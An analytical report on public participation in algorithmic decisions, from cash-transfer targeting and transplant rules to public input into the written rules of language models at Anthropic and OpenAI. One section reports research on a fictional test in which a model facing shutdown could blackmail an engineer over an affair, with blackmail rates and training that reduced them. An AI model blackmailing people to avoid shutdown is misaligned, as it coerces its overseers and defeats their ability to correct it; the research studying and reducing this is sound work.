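Every group went through the three stages in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so discussion alone may explain much of the increase. The program's scores also discouraged people from using their control. In one group, a member wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and that person agreed. A third member pointed out that the giver's score would fall, and the group left the division as it was.

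The result is both encouraging and worrying for an agency, because a chance to object can make people happier with a decision that was already reasonable but could equally make them happier with a bad one. Twelve people in the study blamed unsatisfactory results on what participants had entered rather than on the program.

### What participation costs

Participation in Indonesia cost less than the formula because a meeting replaced a door-to-door survey. The meetings cost $65 per neighbourhood to run, compared with $146 for the formula and $166 for the combination. Including the value of residents' time raised these figures to $110, $153 and $213. The combination cost the most and was no more accurate than the meetings alone.

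All three amounts are large compared with the roughly $49 that each neighbourhood received in the experiment. But the national programme paid each household $10 a month, or about $1,900 a year for the same number of households, so even the most expensive method would have cost about a tenth as much as a year's payments.

Participation usually adds to an agency's costs without replacing an existing expense. In Snohomish County, payments to the 29 people who finished the assembly came to about $14,500, not counting facilitators, childcare and 15,000 letters. Involving people for longer costs more. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes a discussion among 20 researchers, industry practitioners and campaigners about how to involve citizens throughout the life of an AI system. One of them said that monthly meetings would be possible "only if the budget covers childcare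 and travel".

*A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) points out that people may feel ashamed when their neighbours publicly identify them as poor, a harm that doesn't appear in a budget.

### The evidence so far

The table brings together the main studies and cases, apart from those on language models.

| Setting | Participants | Comparator | Simulated or live | What changed |
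|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments, Indonesia | Residents of 431 neighbourhoods | Government formula | Live, randomised | Who was paid; fewer complaints |
| Investment game | Thousands of online players | Standard rules, a rule trained without human data, human referees | Live, for small sums | Payments; most players preferred the learned rule |
| Heart transplants | 26 people from academic communities | Existing rules, ranking by years gained | Simulated | Who got hearts, slightly more equally than under ranking by years gained |
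| Dividing snacks | 71 people | The same people's earlier ratings | Live, in a laboratory | Five of 23 divisions; higher fairness ratings |
| Worker qualification | 579 online workers, with no say in the design | Different descriptions of the algorithm | Invented results | No average effect of how the organisation developed it |
| Food donations, Pittsburgh | 23 staff, recipients, volunteers and donors | Dispatchers, chance | Simulated | The formula; fairer distribution |
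| Kidney exchange | 289 members of the public | Arbitrary tie-breaking | Simulated | Which patients were matched, but not how many |
| Wikipedia recruitment | Volunteer organisers | Similar editors without an invitation | Live | The software; no measurable gain for beginners |
| Lung transplants | 196 people in the public exercise | Old rules, other weights | Simulated, then live | The weights; fewer deaths, mostly for other reasons |
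| Welfare checks, Amsterdam | 15-member advisory council | Caseworkers | Live pilot | Some inputs to the model, but not the decision to proceed |
| School hours, Boston | Parents and staff | Old timetable | Withdrawn before use | The goals; later, protest stopped the plan |
| Project funding | Committee members | None | Live | 10 of 32 said the algorithm influenced their choices |

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), the source for the last row, describes a committee that used a co-designed algorithm to choose which projects to fund. One member said the algorithm had relieved the pressure to do everything "right and fairly". This is useful feedback on the algorithm, but without a comparison it can't show that co-design made any difference.

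The evidence is best for changes to specifications, since several projects can trace a change in their software to a participant's request. There is less evidence on decisions, because only the Indonesian experiment randomised real payments and most of the other studies relied on past records. Published case descriptions do not fill this gap, as Mushkani reports that many records in the atlas of participatory projects still lack independent confirmation.

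Perceived fairness often improves when people have some control, though none of these studies followed people for long. Hardly any research has tested the effect on welfare. In the Indonesian simulations, the choice of method made little difference to poverty. No study in the table compares a formula written by participants with one written by experts in live use, so the evidence doesn't show whether participation produces better or worse results for people.

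### A trial that could settle the question

A country that already uses a proxy means test could run the missing comparison. The government would assign neighbourhoods at random to one of three groups:

- **Experts' weights.** The government applies its usual formula.
- **Residents' weights.** Residents rank households at a meeting, and analysts adjust the formula's weights to match the rankings, a method that *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* proposes. Residents must approve the new weights before the government uses them.
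- **Consultation only.** Residents hold the same meeting but know that their ranking is advice, and the government keeps the experts' weights.

All three groups would use the same survey data and software and pay the same share of households. The government should first ask residents whether they want a formula at all, because the trial would not address opponents' objection to scoring itself.

Local officials might override the lists, or come to trust or ignore a formula as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) deals with this problem in trial design. To allow for it, officials who work together should all use the same formula, and the trial should cover several rounds of payments.

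The researchers would measure each of the four effects separately. They could compare the two sets of weights, then apply both to every household to see which results differ. This costs almost nothing and requires no payments, so the government could stop there if the resulting lists were nearly identical. Otherwise, after a year, the researchers would revisit the households whose results differed and measure both their spending and how well off they consider themselves. A survey on fairness would report the answers of recipients and non-recipients separately, to avoid mistaking satisfaction at being selected for a belief that the process was fair.

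Suppose the formulas disagree about six of a neighbourhood's 54 households, with each formula choosing three that the other leaves out. Suppose also that payments reduce severe hardship by 20 percentage points among the residents' choices and by 10 points among the experts' choices. Hardship across all six households would then be 5 points lower under the residents' weights than under the experts', for example 35% instead of 40%. If results within a neighbourhood are slightly correlated (0.05), the trial would need about 305 neighbourhoods in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

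That makes 915 neighbourhoods, compared with 640 in the Indonesian experiment. At that experiment's prices, the surveys and meetings would cost about $173,000, not counting the payments or the follow-up. A government that spends millions on such a programme could afford this.

The consultation group would help explain any change in complaints. If complaints fell as much in that group as under the residents' weights, people mainly wanted to be heard, and the government could keep its formula. If they fell only under the residents' weights, meetings that gave residents no power over the formula would be a poor substitute for letting them set the weights. If the disputed households did equally well under both formulas, supporters of participation would have to argue from people's right to a say rather than from better results.

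## Public input to the rules of language models

The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list the people it will affect, as a government can list the households affected by a formula for cash payments. The same model might summarise a homeless applicant's file, explain a civil war to a pupil and draft a politician's speech, each in a different country. Many of the people it affects never use it, and they share no institution through which to bargain with the developer.

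Developers have to decide how a language model should behave. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish their decisions in long documents, and each has consulted about 1,000 people on the rules.

### How written principles shape a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. It can then produce a careful answer or an abusive one, so developers train it further to favour some answers over others. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred. The resulting values are hard to inspect because they come from many thousands of separate choices.

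In 2022 Anthropic introduced an alternative called Constitutional AI. Its researchers write a list of principles called a constitution. The model drafts an answer to a difficult request, then criticises and rewrites the draft using one of the principles, and the researchers train it on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produces pairs of answers, and software picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers use these choices to train a second model to score answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

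The score is an objective function, but it is based on written principles that people can read. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate these principles much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. People outside the company could also write them.

### Principles from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public what principles a language model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.

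A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The researchers excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data. In a poll that March, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

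Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles. After voting on at least 30 statements, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they excluded a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. Some models can now send emails and use other software, so that statement would now raise a serious question.

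To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, with about two-thirds of the people in group A and one-third in group B. It then multiplied the groups' rates of agreement with each statement:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

A statement that 86% of each group agrees with would score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. A statement supported by 95% of group A and 70% of group B would score only 0.67, even if about 86% of all participants agreed with it too. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the first statement would be included.

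*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates partly answers this. Even if everyone in group A agrees with a statement, 28% of group B, only about a tenth of all participants, can keep it out. But if the same number of objectors are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and gets in. The rule therefore protects people who vote alike on many subjects, but it would not protect blind participants who disagreed with everyone else only about how a chatbot should describe pictures.

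The researchers also merged similar winning statements, so that an idea submitted by several people would count only once, and reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, and had several people edit independently and then resolve their disagreements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such choices affect how well the final text represents the public.

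They also acknowledge that nobody asked participants what the model should do when two principles conflict, which is a larger gap. The principles had no weights, so the model had to settle these conflicts. Harsanyi's problem of missing weights arises here too, even though the public wrote the principles.

### What the public's text changed

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour.

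The researchers trained the two models identically except for the constitution. Most other cases in which participants helped write a specification lack such a comparison.

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by users (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
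| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The models were equally capable, and users found them about equally helpful. When users compared how harmful the models were, the scores differed by 22 points, which means users would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time. It is unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call this score "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text.

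The bias test consists of questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two people was forgetful when the story mentions only their ages. A biased model answers with stereotypes. The public's model did so less often, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Caution may explain some of the improvement, since the public's model also declined to give opinions more often in a separate test on politics. As a result, its answers on that test were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. That isn't necessarily a failure, because people who ask for an impartial chatbot may not want it to repeat their views.

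The models also differed in conversation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model refused to answer.

The experiment shows that the public can write principles that work about as well as a developer's. It is weaker evidence that public input reduces bias, because the researchers trained only one model on each text, and rewriting Anthropic's principles without consulting anyone might also have changed the bias scores. A third model, trained on Anthropic's principles after its staff had revised them for accessibility, would have helped separate the effect of the wording from the effect of asking the public.

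Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. It added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution, according to its 2024 model card for Claude 3.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write principles. The company's rules are in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.

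Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI had chosen requests where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec, which probably made the task easier than commenting on a long policy document.

To find where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the text to its model GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same answers by the document's rules. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

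The 80% figure is a doubtful measure of support for the Model Spec. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so it might have ranked many answers the same way without the document. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank them again with no rules, or with rules that few people would accept.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. But a researcher could not read every response from a much larger group.

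Staff then reviewed the proposals and adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives an example of each.

| What participants supported | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted as a clarification | It fitted the existing rules |
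| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individual voters on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

The refusal is defensible. One message tailored to one voter may seem harmless, but a campaign could send a different message to each of a million voters. Participants judged each conversation separately, so they had no reason to consider this. However, OpenAI could have explained the danger and asked them again. It did not show them the final proposals, so it can't be sure that even the changes it adopted were what they wanted.

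This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the company kept every decision. OpenAI also warns that public input is less likely to change rules that are higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. No user or business can override the highest rules, so the public has the least influence over the rules it can't opt out of.

### Who writes the rules in 2026

Neither company appears to have held another public exercise to revise its rules in 2026, although OpenAI has made further use of the 2025 responses. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. Participants wrote some of the criteria and rated others on a scale from −10 to 10.

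The full collection preserves disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it includes one criterion that the chatbot should avoid moral or religious comment unless the user wants it, and another that it should give the Islamic context. A shorter version of the collection keeps up to four popular criteria that do not conflict. For this question, it keeps criteria for a neutral tone, evidence, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but none about Islam. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

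They tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the requests, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so the scores are a poor guide to what any one person prefers. They are a fair guide to the group's preferences, matching its average ranking on about 75% of comparisons.

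OpenAI's staff still write and approve the rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI also says it has made many changes in response to public feedback.

Anthropic replaced its list of principles for its model, Claude, with a much longer constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) names five people as its authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Lawfare asked whether outsiders would ever have real authority to amend the constitution.

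The new constitution is also a different kind of text from the one the public rewrote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a change from a short list of principles to a long explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. A thousand people can vote on whether an AI should be respectful, but they could not easily write or vote on a 20,000-word argument. A small group of them could meet for several weekends, as the residents of Snohomish County did, and propose amendments with reasons.

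Who writes the constitution has become a public issue. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026), an October article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, profiled the ethicists who shape it. Readers who distrust these ethicists would have less reason for suspicion if a representative group had approved the main principles, though they might instead distrust the people who chose the group.

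### Does changing the text change the conduct?

Public input to a written rule matters little if the model doesn't follow the rule. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether their models followed particular principles. *C3AI* (2025) later tested whether models do, and found that they followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. This is a concern for the public's constitution, which consisted mostly of principles about what to do.

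*C3AI* also describes earlier research in which training on a few general principles, such as doing what is good for humanity, made a model fairly harmless, while more specific principles helped control finer details of its behaviour. This may be why the public's model and Anthropic's were so similar overall. Almost any sensible set of principles would have taught them not to be abusive, and the public's wording mattered more for narrower questions, such as whether to discuss the moon landing.

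The best evidence that written principles can influence a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied tests in which a model could achieve its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one fictional scenario, the model works as an email assistant and comes across evidence that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It could use the affair to blackmail the engineer.

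The researchers gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Examples of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | Close to zero |

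Training on examples in which a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice worked best, although these examples looked least like the tests. It also needed about a tenth as much text as training on scenarios similar to the tests. To create the examples, Claude drafted advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so most of the improvement came from this step, which used the constitution most directly.

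In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't discuss the blackmail scenario.

However, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples very similar to the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate, broader audits. Their successes concerned blackmail and sabotage, which almost any set of principles would forbid. It may be harder to teach a model a particular kind of tact or impartiality that holds in every setting. A developer therefore can't assume that a new principle will work just because a similar one did.

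OpenAI likewise says that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, training can accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and no training covers every situation.

Participants risk adding a principle that affects only some conversations. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of teaching one company's values, but did not test whether changing a single principle changes the matching behaviour. A developer could test this by training two models on constitutions that differ only in one principle, such as one about accessibility, and comparing them in ordinary conversation, in tasks where the model uses other software, and in several languages. If the models differed only in English conversation, the participants would have changed the model's behaviour much less than the published constitution suggested.

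### One public or many

Participants in the American exercise disagreed little, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a single set of rules. Huang and colleagues measured division on a scale from 0, where everyone votes the same way, to 1, where votes for and against are equal. The median statement scored 0.25, the score a statement gets if 80% of people agree and 5% disagree.

People can easily agree that an AI should be respectful but, as Huang and colleagues recognise, they may still disagree about how to apply that principle. All the study's participants were also American adults, and its rule for selecting statements removed the most divisive ones.

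People disagree more when they judge actual answers on sensitive subjects. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, contains ratings of 21 language models by 1,500 people from 75 countries, collected in more than 8,000 conversations. It concentrates on controversial topics and links each rating to information about the rater. The models' rankings depended partly on who rated them, so a developer that asks only Americans could choose a different model from one that asks people across the world.

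Even a global survey can miss disagreement if the answers on offer are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* found that people in five countries differed far more in their preferences than 21 leading models did in their answers. If someone asks whether to move away from ageing parents for a better job, four models might all recommend following one's own ambitions and differ only in tone. A person who puts family duty first cannot express this by ranking those answers. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied answers and collected 233,319 comparisons. OpenAI also generated answers from different points of view for its survey.

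In *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), Harini Suresh, Emily Tseng and colleagues argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose, because participation depends on a specific context. They would rather involve people in particular applications, and in shared rules and technical tools for a whole field such as health care, finance or journalism.

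Suppose several cities use a language model to summarise housing applicants' files for caseworkers. In a global survey, a resident could say that the model should be fair, which would tell the cities very little. If her own city asked her, she could say that a summary should not mention an eviction that a court later overturned. Tenants' groups and housing agencies from all the cities could then build a shared set of test files, and the cities could refuse to buy any model that made this mistake on them. Each city would benefit from the tests without having to start from scratch, which partly answers the complaint that participation is too expensive to repeat everywhere.

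The developer's rules still matter, even though this case for local participation is convincing. Many people use a chatbot directly, with no agency or professional body to organise a consultation. A small advice service may be unable to afford one, and will probably use the model unchanged. In both companies' systems, the developer's instructions take precedence over those of the business using the model, which in turn take precedence over the user's. If the developer forbids detailed discussion of sexual violence, for example, a support service for survivors cannot change that, however carefully it consults them. The hierarchy also gives the city more control over the summaries than Ruth has, so she would still depend on the city's willingness to share that control.

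Some decisions affect everyone and cannot be made by a single city or hospital, such as how fast developers should build more powerful AI systems. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly to consider this question. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The rules that users cannot override also affect everyone and cannot be set locally, so they are the strongest candidates for global input.

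For the remaining rules, a developer could offer several sets of defaults, which OpenAI raises as a possibility for future work. Somebody would then have to decide which users get which set. One set per country would be simple to run, but it would put a secular user in a religious country under the majority's rules. In PRISM and the later datasets, people disagree within countries as well as between them. Letting users choose would avoid this problem, but it would not help people like Ruth, because the caseworker would choose the settings for the summary of her file.
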